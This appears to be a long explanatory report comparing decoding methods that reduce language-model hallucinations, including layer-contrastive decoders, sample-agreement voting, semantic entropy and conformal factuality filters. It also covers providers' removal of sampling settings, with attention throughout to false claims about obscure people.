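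Like DoLa, END makes models abstain less. On TruthfulQA, Llama-2-7B-chat's abstentions fell from 20.3% to 5.5%, and its false answers fell from 41.6% to 33.3%. Qwen-2-7B's abstentions fell from 34.2% to 8.6%, but its false answers rose from 26.4% to 29.3%.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, argue that comparing layers at every token interferes with easy words. Their decoder, ActLCD, uses a small trained program to decide at each step whether to use DoLa's contrast or greedy decoding. In training, the program loses five points for missing a step that needed the contrast and one point for using it unnecessarily.

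They tested it on 120 prompts from LongFact, a collection of questions that call for long, factual answers. Their precision and recall figures for Llama-3.1-8B imply roughly these numbers of claims per answer:

| Decoder | True claims | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 118 | 21 | 84.7% |
| DoLa | 107 | 19 | 85.2% |
| SLED | 101 | 19 | 84.2% |
| ActLCD | 125 | 19 | 86.6% |

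DoLa and SLED removed about two false claims per answer but also lost 11 and 17 true ones, respectively. ActLCD removed a similar number of false claims and added true ones, but its results were inconsistent across models. On GLM-4-9B, precision rose by 2.2 points, but the average answer lost about seven true claims. On Gemma-2-9B, precision barely changed. GPT-4o-mini extracted and judged all the claims, and a difference of two claims in about 140 is small for an automatic judge.

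Two further variants extrapolate from how token scores change across layers. *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Das, Jin and colleagues, 2024) projects token probabilities beyond the last layer before making the contrast. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to each token's scores across the layers, with reported gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA.

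### How DESCAPE scores a token

*Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) starts from an experiment on the model rather than an assumption about its upper layers. Each layer contains a block called an MLP, which earlier research linked to recalling facts. The researchers took questions the model could answer, switched off these blocks in seven neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. It fell most for layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and for layers 20 to 26 in Mistral-7B.

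For any candidate token v, the contribution of those layers is

δ(v) = ln p(v) − ln p_off(v)

where p_off is the probability with the blocks switched off. This signal was near zero for words such as "the" and high for names and numbers. Very high values were more common among false tokens than among others. Ryu and colleagues therefore treat a moderate value as a good sign and an extreme one as a warning. DoLa and END have no such upper limit, and keep rewarding a token the more its probability grows.

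Running the model twice for every token would be slow, so the researchers trained a probe, a small network that estimates δ from the model's internal state and the candidate token. Their decoder, DESCAPE, then gives each candidate the score

S(v) = ln p(v) − 0.5 × max(0, δ(v) − 3) + bonus

The bonus is 0.3 if δ(v) is at least 0.5 and less than 3, and zero otherwise. DESCAPE is a form of beam search that keeps five partial answers, considers 12 next tokens for each, and ranks the results by their accumulated scores.

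Suppose Leeds has a probability of 0.50 and York 0.46, as before, and that the probe gives Leeds a signal of 5 and York a signal of 2:

Leeds: −0.69 − 0.5 × (5 − 3) = −1.69

York: −0.78 + 0.3 = −0.48

York now ranks first. In a real example, the question was which country in Northern Europe has had the best results in the PISA school tests since 2015. The model answered Finland with greedy decoding and gave the reference answer, Estonia, with DESCAPE.

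The probe makes mistakes, and true facts can also produce high signals, so the penalty could remove correct tokens. This seems rare. On short questions, when the model ranked the correct token first, DESCAPE kept it first at least 97.9% of the time. The paper has no figure for how often the method displaces a wrong first choice.

### The biography test

Ryu and colleagues also ran the main layer-based decoders on biographies with three models, and scored the results with FActScore. The prompt asked for three to five sentences containing only verified facts. The scores are percentages of claims with support:

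| Decoder | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 47.1 | 47.0 | 40.7 |
| Beam search | 44.9 | 48.2 | 41.4 |
| DoLa | 47.3 | 45.6 | 28.6 |
| SLED | 49.3 | 45.0 | 39.1 |
| END | 37.2 | 21.6 | 38.3 |
| ActLCD | 43.2 | 46.7 | 40.9 |
| DESCAPE | 67.2 | 47.9 | 40.8 |

Apart from DESCAPE on Llama, no layer-based decoder beat greedy decoding by more than 2.2 points, and several did much worse. DoLa scored 12 points below greedy decoding on Qwen, consistent with the losses that Da Silva and colleagues found with the Qwen 2 models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, because Ryu and colleagues ran them with default settings. END's answers were especially long, averaging 121 tokens on Natural Questions with Llama, compared with 12 for greedy decoding. But a developer who wants a safeguard for every name cannot tune the decoder for each kind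 of question either.

DESCAPE hardly changed the scores of Mistral and Qwen, and ordinary beam search did slightly better on both. Qwen's highest score, 44.0, came from Self-Refine, which has the model criticise its answer and rewrite it. This takes about seven times as much computation per token.

The internal signal probably accounts for only part of the 20-point gain on Llama. In a small pilot test on 100 biographies, the DESCAPE decoder scored 57.8 with the penalty and bonus switched off and 61.6 with both on, so the signal added less than four points. The pilot used a different sample from the main test, so its scores are not directly comparable with the 47.1 for greedy decoding. Other features of the decoder, such as its adjustment for length and its removal of duplicate partial answers, may have contributed more than the signal.

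Shorter answers or more abstentions could also have raised the score. The paper doesn't report the biographies' length, number of claims or abstention rate, so it is impossible to tell whether they kept their useful content. The indirect evidence does not suggest that answers got shorter. On Natural Questions, DESCAPE increased Llama's average answer from 12 tokens to 44 and left the other two models' answers at about the same length. In the appendix, the greedy decoding and DESCAPE biographies of George Washington are similar in length, as are the two of Jacques Cousteau. The DESCAPE biography of Washington omits the greedy version's false claim that he graduated from the College of William & Mary.

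Abstentions are harder to rule out. On trivia questions that require several steps of reasoning, refusals rose only from 0.3% with beam search to 1.7% with DESCAPE. But Washington and Cousteau are famous, and a model is much more likely to decline when it has seen little about someone. Checking the supported claims and abstentions for the least-known people in the test would settle the question.

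Llama's longer answers reduced its exact matches on Natural Questions from 10.1% to 1.8%, because that measure accepts only the bare answer. Under a looser measure, which accepts any answer containing the correct phrase, DESCAPE did at least as well as greedy decoding with Llama on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The printed table for this measure contains an error, since it gives Qwen fewer loose matches than exact ones on TriviaQA. The columns for the two tests may be swapped, which would not change the conclusion for Llama. Because the looser measure checks only for the correct phrase, a reply with the right town and an invented conviction would count as correct.

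On TruthfulQA, DESCAPE took 27.5 milliseconds per token with Llama, about 10% more than greedy decoding and less than the 38.5 milliseconds of ordinary beam search. Its answers on Natural Questions are longer than those from greedy decoding, so if the time per token is similar there, an average Llama reply would take about four times as long.

For little-known people, the main obstacle may be that the model never learned the fact. DESCAPE considers 12 candidates for each partial answer. In the confident errors that Huang and colleagues studied, the correct answer usually ranked below the top 12 when the subject was obscure, so a decoder like DESCAPE would often not consider it. Ryu and colleagues say that their method does not distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to retrieve it, and they suggest using the signal to trigger abstentions in future. Abstaining could help a private person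 more than choosing a different name or date, since the model may have no correct one to choose.

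## Decoders that compare several answers

Other decoders get extra information by asking the model the same question several times. They assume that a model tends to repeat the facts it has learned well and to vary the details it makes up. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai fit this pattern. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers to testimony, which is more credible when witnesses agree. But unlike independent witnesses, who can correct one another, the samples all come from one model and share any error it learned from its training text.

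### Keeping what most answers agree on

Suppose a model writes five short biographies of the invented engineer, who was born in York and has no convictions:

1. She was born in York, studied civil engineering in Sheffield and designed two footbridges. A court convicted her of fraud.
2. She was born in Leeds, studied civil engineering in Sheffield, designed two footbridges and taught at a technical college.
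3. She was born in Hull and studied civil engineering in Sheffield. A court convicted her of fraud.
4. She was born in York, studied civil engineering in Sheffield and designed two footbridges. A court convicted her of theft.
5. She was born in Bath, studied civil engineering in Sheffield and designed two footbridges. A court convicted her of fraud.

A simple filter keeps the claims that appear in at least three of the five:

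| Claim | True? | Biographies | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil engineering in Sheffield | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| Two footbridges | Yes | 4 | Yes |
| Fraud conviction | No | 3 | Yes |
| Born in York | Yes | 2 | No |
| Born in Leeds, Hull or Bath | No | 1 each | No |
| Taught at a technical college | Yes | 1 | No |
| Theft conviction | No | 1 | No |

The filter removes the scattered errors, which are the wrong birthplaces and the theft conviction, but keeps the fraud conviction. It also drops two true claims, her birthplace and her teaching, because too few biographies mention them.

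If the samples are independent and each contains a given claim with probability p, the chance that the claim survives is

P(kept) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Share of single answers with the claim | Chance that the filter keeps it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 90% | 99% |

The filter makes rare claims rarer and common claims more common, much as a low temperature does. If 5% of single answers contain an accusation, about 500 of 10,000 readers see it without the filter and about 12 with it. An accusation in 60% of answers reaches more readers with the filter than without it.

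Voting on claims does have an advantage over lowering the temperature, which acts on one token at a time. In the earlier example, a lower temperature made accusations more common because all fourteen began with the same word. The filter counts each accusation separately. Each has a probability of 5%, so the chance that at least one passes the filter is below 2%. This advantage depends on how finely the program separates claims. If it treats fraud, theft and the rest as one claim, "she has a criminal record", that claim appears in 70% of the samples and passes the filter 84% of the time.

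### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers requires a way to tell when two of them mean the same thing. "York" and "She comes from York" are different strings, so ordinary entropy counts them as disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid this in three steps. They sample several answers, usually ten, and use a language model to group them, placing two answers together if each implies the other. Then they calculate entropy over the groups:

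SE = −Σ_c P(c) × ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of meaning c. When the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of sampled answers with that meaning works about as well. In the five biographies, York has a share of 0.4 and three other towns have 0.2 each, so the semantic entropy of the birthplace is 1.33. If five answers to a direct question about her convictions all named fraud, the semantic entropy would be zero, the same as for a well-known fact.

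Semantic entropy only flags uncertain answers, so a developer still has to decide what to do with them, such as deleting the claim or abstaining. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it scored an average of 0.79 at separating right from wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy and 0.5 for chance.

The same researchers also tested the method on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They extracted 150 claims and labelled each as true or false by hand. The method scored each claim by writing questions that the claim might answer, sampling three new answers to each question and averaging the entropies. This separated true from false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

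Rebuilding questions from claims could cause problems with accusations, because a question such as "What crime did a court convict her of?" presupposes a conviction. If the new answers name different crimes, the entropy is high and the claim gets flagged. But if the question leads the model to name the same false crime each time, the entropy is low and the accusation looks reliable.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. This may matter more with newer models, since Huang and colleagues found that semantic entropy performed close to chance for the instruction-trained models they tested. False claims late in an answer may also be harder to catch. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy in four Qwen3 models was about 30% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on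 the first false claim in a run.

### Integrative Decoding

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Decoding*, use agreement to choose each token as the model writes. The method first samples several answers at a temperature of 0.7. For each one, it builds a new prompt consisting of the question, that sampled answer and the question again, with an instruction to answer it once more. The model processes all these prompts in parallel. At each step, the decoder chooses the token v with the highest total

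score(v) = Σ_j ln p(v | prompt j, new text so far)

It then adds that token to the new text under every prompt, so they all produce a single shared answer.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a very low probability under one prompt can outweigh high probabilities under the others. Suppose three prompts give a token that would begin an accusation probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.001, and give a harmless alternative 0.05, 0.05 and 0.3. The products are 0.00036 and 0.00075, so the harmless token wins, whereas a majority vote would have chosen the accusation. But a sampled answer that merely leaves out the accusation may not push the accusing token's probability that low.

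The biography test asked for five major achievements of each of 250 computer scientists, and GPT-4 checked them against Wikipedia. The paper's headline figure for this test, a gain of 15.4%, is in percentage points. It comes from LLaMA-3-8B, whose accuracy rose from 26.6% to 42.0%, a relative increase of 58%. It is also the best of six results:

| Model | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, Integrative | Supported, greedy | Supported, Integrative | Unsupported, greedy | Unsupported, Integrative |
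|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.81 | 0.87 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 26.6% | 42.0% | 1.28 | 2.00 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% | 22.6% | 0.93 | 1.11 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 29.1% | 35.5% | 1.45 | 1.74 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 37.2% | 52.4% | 1.80 | 2.52 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 28.7% | 36.2% | 1.44 | 1.81 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The unsupported counts are estimates based on the accuracy and the number of supported statements. Cheng and colleagues did not report a response rate, but the figures imply that the models listed nearly five statements per person with either decoder, so they must rarely have abstained. The gain comes from replacing unsupported statements with supported ones. In the same test, DoLa changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +0.5 points.

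The method also worked on larger models, with gains of 3.3 to 10.5 points for Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. On the long answers of LongFact, precision rose by 0.6 to 2.2 points and recall by 1.9 to 11.4 points, so the gain in precision did not come from leaving out information.

One example suggests that comparing samples can also make answers less specific. When the prompt asked for the achievements of the software engineer David Parnas, greedy decoding produced five statements, three of them false, including one that credited him with a technique called "slicing". Integrative Decoding produced five that GPT-4 accepted, but some were quite general, such as the statement that Parnas stressed clear structure in software systems. Different samples are more likely to agree on a general statement than on a specific one.

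Even with Integrative Decoding, about half of the best model's statements and more than four fifths of the worst model's were unsupported. A decoder that almost always fills a list of five is a poor choice for describing someone the model has learned very little about.

### ConGrs, which can abstain

Ghosh and colleagues propose ConGrs, short for "consensus graphs". The method samples five complete answers at a temperature of 0.9 and lines up their words with an algorithm that biologists use to compare protein sequences. Between the stretches of text that all five answers share, a second language model groups the passages that mean the same thing. The decoder keeps content that appears in at least a set share of the answers, and the second model rewrites it as readable prose. If only fragments remain, the method abstains.

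With five samples, a threshold of 0.3 requires a passage to appear in two answers, and a threshold of 0.5 requires three. Ghosh and colleagues tested both on 100 people from the FActScore biographies:

| Model and method | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Response rate | Supported per prompt | Unsupported per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, average sample | 19.2 | 8.5 | 97% | 18.6 | 8.2 |
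| Qwen2.5-72B, two of five | 20.8 | 6.0 | 92% | 19.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, three of five | 17.5 | 3.0 | 85% | 14.8 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, average sample | 16.4 | 6.5 | 59% | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, two of five | 22.2 | 2.7 | 46% | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, three of five | 18.4 | 1.8 | 43% | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B, average sample | 26.0 | 7.8 | 98% | 25.3 | 7.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B, two of five | 26.8 | 4.6 | 92% | 24.7 | 4.2 |
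| OLMo-2-32B, three of five | 18.7 | 2.8 | 83% | 15.5 | 2.3 |

The last two columns multiply the counts by the response rate, so an abstention contributes zero claims. This assumes that the paper's counts cover only the biographies the model wrote, as they appear to. The correction matters most for Llama, whose biographies seem to gain almost six supported claims under the two-of-five rule. Most of that gain disappears when abstentions are included, probably because the remaining biographies are of better-known people.

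The two-of-five rule keeps useful content within about 6% of the average sample for all three models and cuts unsupported claims by 32% to 67%. No layer-based decoder had comparable results on several models. The three-of-five rule removes 69% to 80% of unsupported claims, but also 18% to 39% of supported ones.

Explicit counting seems essential. When Ghosh and colleagues simply asked another model to write a consensus of the five Qwen answers, the result had 9.0 unsupported claims per biography, slightly more than the average sample. Beam search on the same model produced 8.1.

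When ConGrs declined to write a biography, it mostly withheld text that had little support. Under the two-of-five rule, Qwen's original answers about the people ConGrs abstained on had an average precision of 31%, compared with 68% for everyone. Under the three-of-five rule, the figures were 20% and 64%.

A test that asked for details of invented meetings between historical figures is closer to a question about a crime that never happened. OLMo-2-32B supplied details in 25% of its ordinary answers, but in only 10% under the two-of-five rule and 6% under the three-of-five rule. The other large models almost always declined without either rule, so there was little to improve.

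Errors that the model repeats across samples still get through. In a smaller test with ten samples for each of 25 people, Ghosh and colleagues required text to appear in seven of the ten answers. The resulting biographies still averaged 1.7 unsupported claims and 9.6 supported ones. Five biographies of the Russian footballer Roman Pavlyuchenko gave five different birth dates, all wrong, which the filter would drop. But four of them also falsely said he started his career in Spartak Moscow's youth system, and a majority rule would probably keep that claim.

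The way ConGrs groups passages could also let in some scattered errors. Its instructions tell the second model to treat two passages as equivalent if one contains only part of the other's information, and the decoder keeps the longest passage in each group. If two answers said that the engineer went to court and a third said that she went to court and received a prison sentence, the decoder could keep the prison claim because the group has three votes, although only one answer mentions prison. The rewriting step causes fewer problems. When the researchers checked 100 biographies by hand, they found that it had added two claims, altered two and dropped five.

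Voting, unlike most uses of sampling, can benefit from a higher temperature because made-up details then vary more. With Qwen at a temperature of 2 and the three-of-five rule, unsupported claims fell to 1.65 per biography, and the response rate fell from 85% to 75%. Some errors that usually recur across answers might also lose their majority, since the confident errors Huang and colleagues studied recurred less often at higher temperatures.

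### What the extra samples cost

These methods take far more computation than changing the temperature. With four samples on one data-centre graphics card, Integrative Decoding took 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding, and the main tests used up to 16 samples. Accuracy generally rose with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each doubling gives about the same improvement but takes twice the computation.

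Building and merging a consensus graph took 33 seconds per biography, or 12 seconds when the calls to the second model, about 29 in all, ran in parallel. These times apparently exclude generating the five answers, since the paper lists 0.01 seconds for choosing the shortest of them. An older method that splits every answer into claims took 247 seconds and used nearly six times as many of the second model's tokens.

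Semantic entropy takes little compute for one short question but much more for a biography. The GPT-4 biographies had about seven claims each, so asking even one question per claim would require 21 additional answers, plus the compute to group them.

A chatbot normally displays its first words while it is still writing the rest. A decoder that compares complete answers can't show anything until it has finished all of them, so the reader notices the full delay.

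### Filtering to a stated error rate

Ghosh and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the user. Conformal filtering sets it from data to meet a chosen error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply it as follows:

1. Collect the model's answers to n calibration prompts, split them into claims and label each claim as true or false.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, such as the share of sampled answers that agree with it.
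3. For each calibration answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim.
4. Sort these n cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. α is the acceptable error rate.
5. Delete every claim in a new answer that scores below this cut-off.

The result is a guarantee about the whole answer:

P(all remaining claims are true) ≥ 1 − α

For the proof, suppose there are nine calibration people and α is 0.2, so the filter uses the eighth-lowest cut-off. If the new person comes from the same pool as the other nine, the cut-off that her answer needs is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the filter's.

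If the eighth cut-off is 0.55 and the score is the share of agreeing samples, the engineer's filtered biography keeps the claims about her degree and her footbridges, along with the false claim of a fraud conviction, which scores 0.6. The guarantee still holds, because it allows a false claim to remain in one answer out of five. Like factual precision, the guarantee counts a false conviction the same as any other false claim.

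The proof holds no matter how poor the confidence score is, because an answer with no claims left counts as correct. A poor score makes the filter delete more claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the filter to answers built from several rounds of document searches and notes that a stricter target can leave fewer claims or an empty response.

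Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of GPT-4 biographies with no false claims from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims, though they had labelled only 25 biographies. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found the problem harder with GPT-3.5 and 8,516 names from Wikipedia. The confidence scores matched the truth so poorly that the researchers allowed up to three false claims per biography in their main biography tests to avoid deleting too much, a guarantee that offers little protection to someone whom a single false claim could ruin.

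Deleting sentences can also leave an answer disjointed. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), a language model merges the surviving claims into a new paragraph. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues point out in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) that this kind of repair can introduce new false claims after the filtering.

Their alternative leaves each answer intact. It samples 20 complete answers, scores each by multiplying the confidence scores of its claims, and discards those below a calibrated threshold. It then picks at random from the remaining answers and an abstention, which always has some weight. With the paper's settings, if m of the 20 answers pass, the chance of abstaining is

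0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × m / 20)

This is 10% when all 20 pass, 53% when two pass and 100% when none do.

Emmenegger and colleagues compared this method with the claim filter on 682 people from FActScore, using Llama-3.3-70B. Both methods met their targets. The claim filter trimmed everyone's biography, while the new method abstained on difficult cases and left longer biographies for the rest. An AI judge preferred the new method's biographies when it produced one, but preferred the claim filter when abstentions were included in the comparison.

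The biographies that the new method produced were slightly more likely to contain a false claim than those from the claim filter. Abstentions count as correct, so a method can meet its target partly by abstaining more often, even if the answers people read are less reliable. Generating the 20 answers took about 30 seconds per prompt on a single graphics card.

### An average guarantee and an obscure person

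All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Technically, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that a new case could have swapped places with any calibration case without changing the probabilities. Calibrating on people with Wikipedia pages and then answering questions about private individuals breaks this condition, as does calibrating on requests for biographies and then answering questions about people's crimes. Cherian and colleagues also warn that users' questions can change over time.

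Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is only an average over people. Suppose 90% of questions are about well-known people and 10% are about obscure people, and the filtered answers contain a false claim 4% of the time for the first group and 64% of the time for the second. The overall rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 64% = 10%, so the developer can truthfully advertise a 90% guarantee.

A 90% guarantee could also hold if every reader got answers free of false claims about nine other people and a false answer about the engineer. It therefore doesn't ensure that nine out of ten readers who look her up will get an answer free of false claims.

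Cherian and colleagues found this kind of gap when they grouped their Wikipedia names by page views. With one cut-off for everyone, answers were substantially less likely to be correct for less popular people, who probably appear rarely in the training text. People whose pages had fewer than 100 views in a month made up only 1.5% of the names, so even a very high error rate for them would hardly affect the average.

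They let the cut-off depend on features such as page views, which brought the error rate close to the target at every level of popularity, but the filter then had to delete more claims about obscure people. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, predicting the cut-off from the wording of the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues' results are compatible, though their method offers no guarantee. A strict voting threshold worked better for rarely viewed people, and a loose one for famous people.

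A guarantee for a group holds only on average within that group. Cherian and colleagues note that an exact guarantee for every individual case is impossible without strong assumptions about the data. Even if a developer calibrates separately for obscure engineers, every answer about one particular engineer could still contain the same false claim of a criminal conviction.

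## Who sets the decoder and where a strict setting can apply

A safety control is a measure that someone can set, keep in force and check. Most of the experiments described so far used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so the researchers could choose any decoder. Commercial models run on the provider's computers, and the provider decides which settings its customers may change. Several recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google leave customers little or no choice.

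### Settings that customers can no longer change

Anthropic removed the temperature, top-p and top-k settings from Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a developer's diary from that month, warned that a request with a non-default value for any of the three would now return an error. Anthropic confirms in its documentation that later models, including Claude Opus 5, also reject such requests, and recommends steering the model with written instructions instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, for its newest models, also tells customers to leave out the three settings.

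The previous version has more specific limits. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, customers who rent that model through Amazon's cloud can set temperature only to 1.0 and top-p only to 0.99, or leave either or both unset. A top-p of 0.99 would remove an accusation with a probability of 0.5% if a harmless token had the other 99.5%, but it would not remove one with a probability of 5%.

OpenAI's rules on sampling settings depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, accepts no custom temperature or top-p and does not return log probabilities, which show how likely each token was. The entry for GPT-6.2, released on November 17, does not mention sampling settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless they have switched reasoning off. They can do that with GPT-6.1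 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A business that wants a low temperature from OpenAI's current range must therefore use one of the less capable models with reasoning switched off. None of the temperature results described earlier suggests that this would be worthwhile.

Google's change is easier to miss. The developer Vincent Schmalbach reports in a blog post that Google's migration guide lists the three settings as deprecated and that two recent models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore them. A program can keep sending a temperature of 0 and receive normal-looking answers, although the setting does nothing. The same can happen when a business reaches a model through an intermediary. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* warns that requests with the removed settings will still succeed but the settings will have no effect. Anthropic's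 error message is less convenient but much safer, because a business that relies on a strict setting learns immediately that it is unavailable.

A business can test whether the temperature setting works by sending one prompt with many acceptable answers, such as a request for a random first name, fifty times at a temperature of 0 and fifty times at 1. If the answers are equally varied at both temperatures, the setting is probably not working.

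### What providers, businesses and users can still do

The provider can still use any decoder it wants, including one that changes with the subject, and for a closed model only the provider can do so. Outsiders cannot directly confirm which decoder is running or whether it has changed. The model can change too. OpenAI updated the version it offers developers as the latest ChatGPT model on October 7 and again on November 24, and says it will keep updating it regularly. A false claim that disappeared under one version could return under the next, even if the decoder stayed the same.

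What a business can build on top of someone else's model depends on how much access a method needs:

| Access needed | Methods |
|---|---|
| Sampling settings in the request | Temperature, top-k, top-p, min-p |
| Probabilities and control at every token | Beam search, factual-nucleus sampling, REAL sampling, Integrative Decoding |
| The model's internal layers | DoLa, SLED, END, ActLCD, PruneCD, DESCAPE |
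| Finished answers only | ConGrs, semantic entropy based on counts, claim filters based on agreement |

The methods in the last row still work with a closed model. One of them, ConGrs, had some of the best results on biographies. These methods need answers that vary, which a fixed temperature of 1 provides, but the business has to pay for every extra answer.

Written instructions are cheaper, although telling a model to abstain when unsure also eliminated many correct answers in the tests by Huang and colleagues. A business could once write the opening words of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. Prefilling would have been useful here because the first token often determines whether the model abstains or makes an accusation. Anthropic has removed this option as well, and a prefilled answer now produces an error on Opus 4.7 and later models.

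Nobody can force people who run open-weight models to use a strict setting. A developer can ship a model with recommended sampling values, but the software that runs it usually treats them as defaults. In Modular's model-serving software, for example, a user's value overrides the one in the model's configuration file. Strict defaults would still protect people when users leave the settings unchanged. They wouldn't stop someone who wants to spread a false accusation, but that person can ask the model to write one and doesn't need a random error.

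### Why temperature zero does not always give the same answer

Anthropic notes that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs, even on the models that accepted it, although in theory it makes a model's answers repeatable. This makes a strict decoder harder to check. A fixed seed, the number that starts the random generator, doesn't guarantee identical outputs either. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says only that the model makes a best effort to return the same response.

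The main cause is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order can change with the hardware or with the number of requests a server processes together. This usually makes no difference to the text, but if Leeds and York have almost equal scores as the engineer's birthplace, a tiny change can put the other town first, and everything the model writes afterwards then builds on that town.

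In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) tested a common speed-up in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one checks them. At a temperature of 0, the speed-up should leave the text unchanged. In 2,859 paired comparisons with models of up to 3 billion parameters, 267 outputs (about 9%) differed from those generated without the speed-up, which Kadadekar attributes to rounding. Switching to another 16-bit number format changed between 36% and 53% of the output.

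Only 10 of the 267 differences changed how an automatic classifier scored the answer for safety. This is reassuring about average behaviour, but the prompts tested refusals, bias and common misconceptions, not biographies. If a harmless sentence and an accusation about a person have nearly equal probability, one harmless answer at a temperature of 0 does not prove that the next reader will get the same answer.

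### Tightening the decoder only for named people

Strict decoding makes stories and lists of ideas dull, so one compromise is to use it only when the text concerns a real person. A named-entity recognizer is a program that can label the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The provider would run it on the user's question and on the answer as the model writes it, lower the temperature whenever it found a person's name, and restore the normal setting when the subject changed. Where a model still accepts a temperature, a business could use a cruder version, checking the question for names before sending it and lowering the temperature if it found one.

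The rule is easiest to apply when the user asks for a biography, because the name comes first. In a sentence such as "Engineers convicted of fraud include", the accusation comes before the name. By the time the recognizer finds a name, the model has already accused that person, and a lower temperature affects only the text that follows. The decoder would have to become strict before the name, based on the words leading up to it.

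A biography usually gives a person's name once and then uses "she", so a decoder that is strict only in sentences containing a name would not be strict when completing "She was convicted of". The program would need to work out whom each pronoun refers to or stay strict until the end of the answer.

The compromise also helps fiction less than it seems to, because most stories are full of named people. To exempt fictional characters from the strict setting, the program has to tell them from real people, typically by looking up each name in a database such as Wikidata. Private individuals are rarely in such databases, so the program would treat them as fictional and leave the loose setting on for the people least able to correct a falsehood. Common names cause the opposite error. Almost any "John Smith" in a short story matches several real people, so the program would apply the strict setting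 to him.

Some people are identifiable without a name. "The head teacher of the only secondary school in the village" refers to one person, and so might "the engineer who designed both footbridges" in the running example. A recognizer that looks for personal names would miss both phrases, though neighbours would know who they meant. A provider could detect many of these descriptions by using a language model as the recognizer, but this would require another model call and produce more false alarms.

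Even with good detection, a strict setting would leave many false accusations in place. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 false accusations produced under normal sampling, half are unlikely choices and half are the model's most likely answer. If the recognizer triggers for 90% of each kind and the strict setting removes 99% of the unlikely ones it reaches, about 555 accusations remain. The total would probably be higher, because a lower temperature makes the most likely accusations more frequent.

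### Detecting the invention instead of the name

A more selective trigger would respond to signs that the model is making something up. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a detector that works while the model is writing. They used web searches to label which names, dates and citations in long answers were invented, then trained simple classifiers to recognise the invented ones from the model's internal activations. On Llama-3.3-70B, their detector scored 0.90 at separating invented from genuine items, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, where 0.5 is chance. It also doesn't require the model to generate extra answers, so it could run on every request.

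A detector trained on made-up entities seems a better basis for a safeguard than a list of names, but it was designed for a somewhat different error. "A court convicted her of fraud" can be false without containing an invented name, date or citation. In the false story about Brian Hood, the mayor and the bribery scandal were both real, and only his role was wrong. The detector may catch some of these errors, but its score on entities doesn't show how many.

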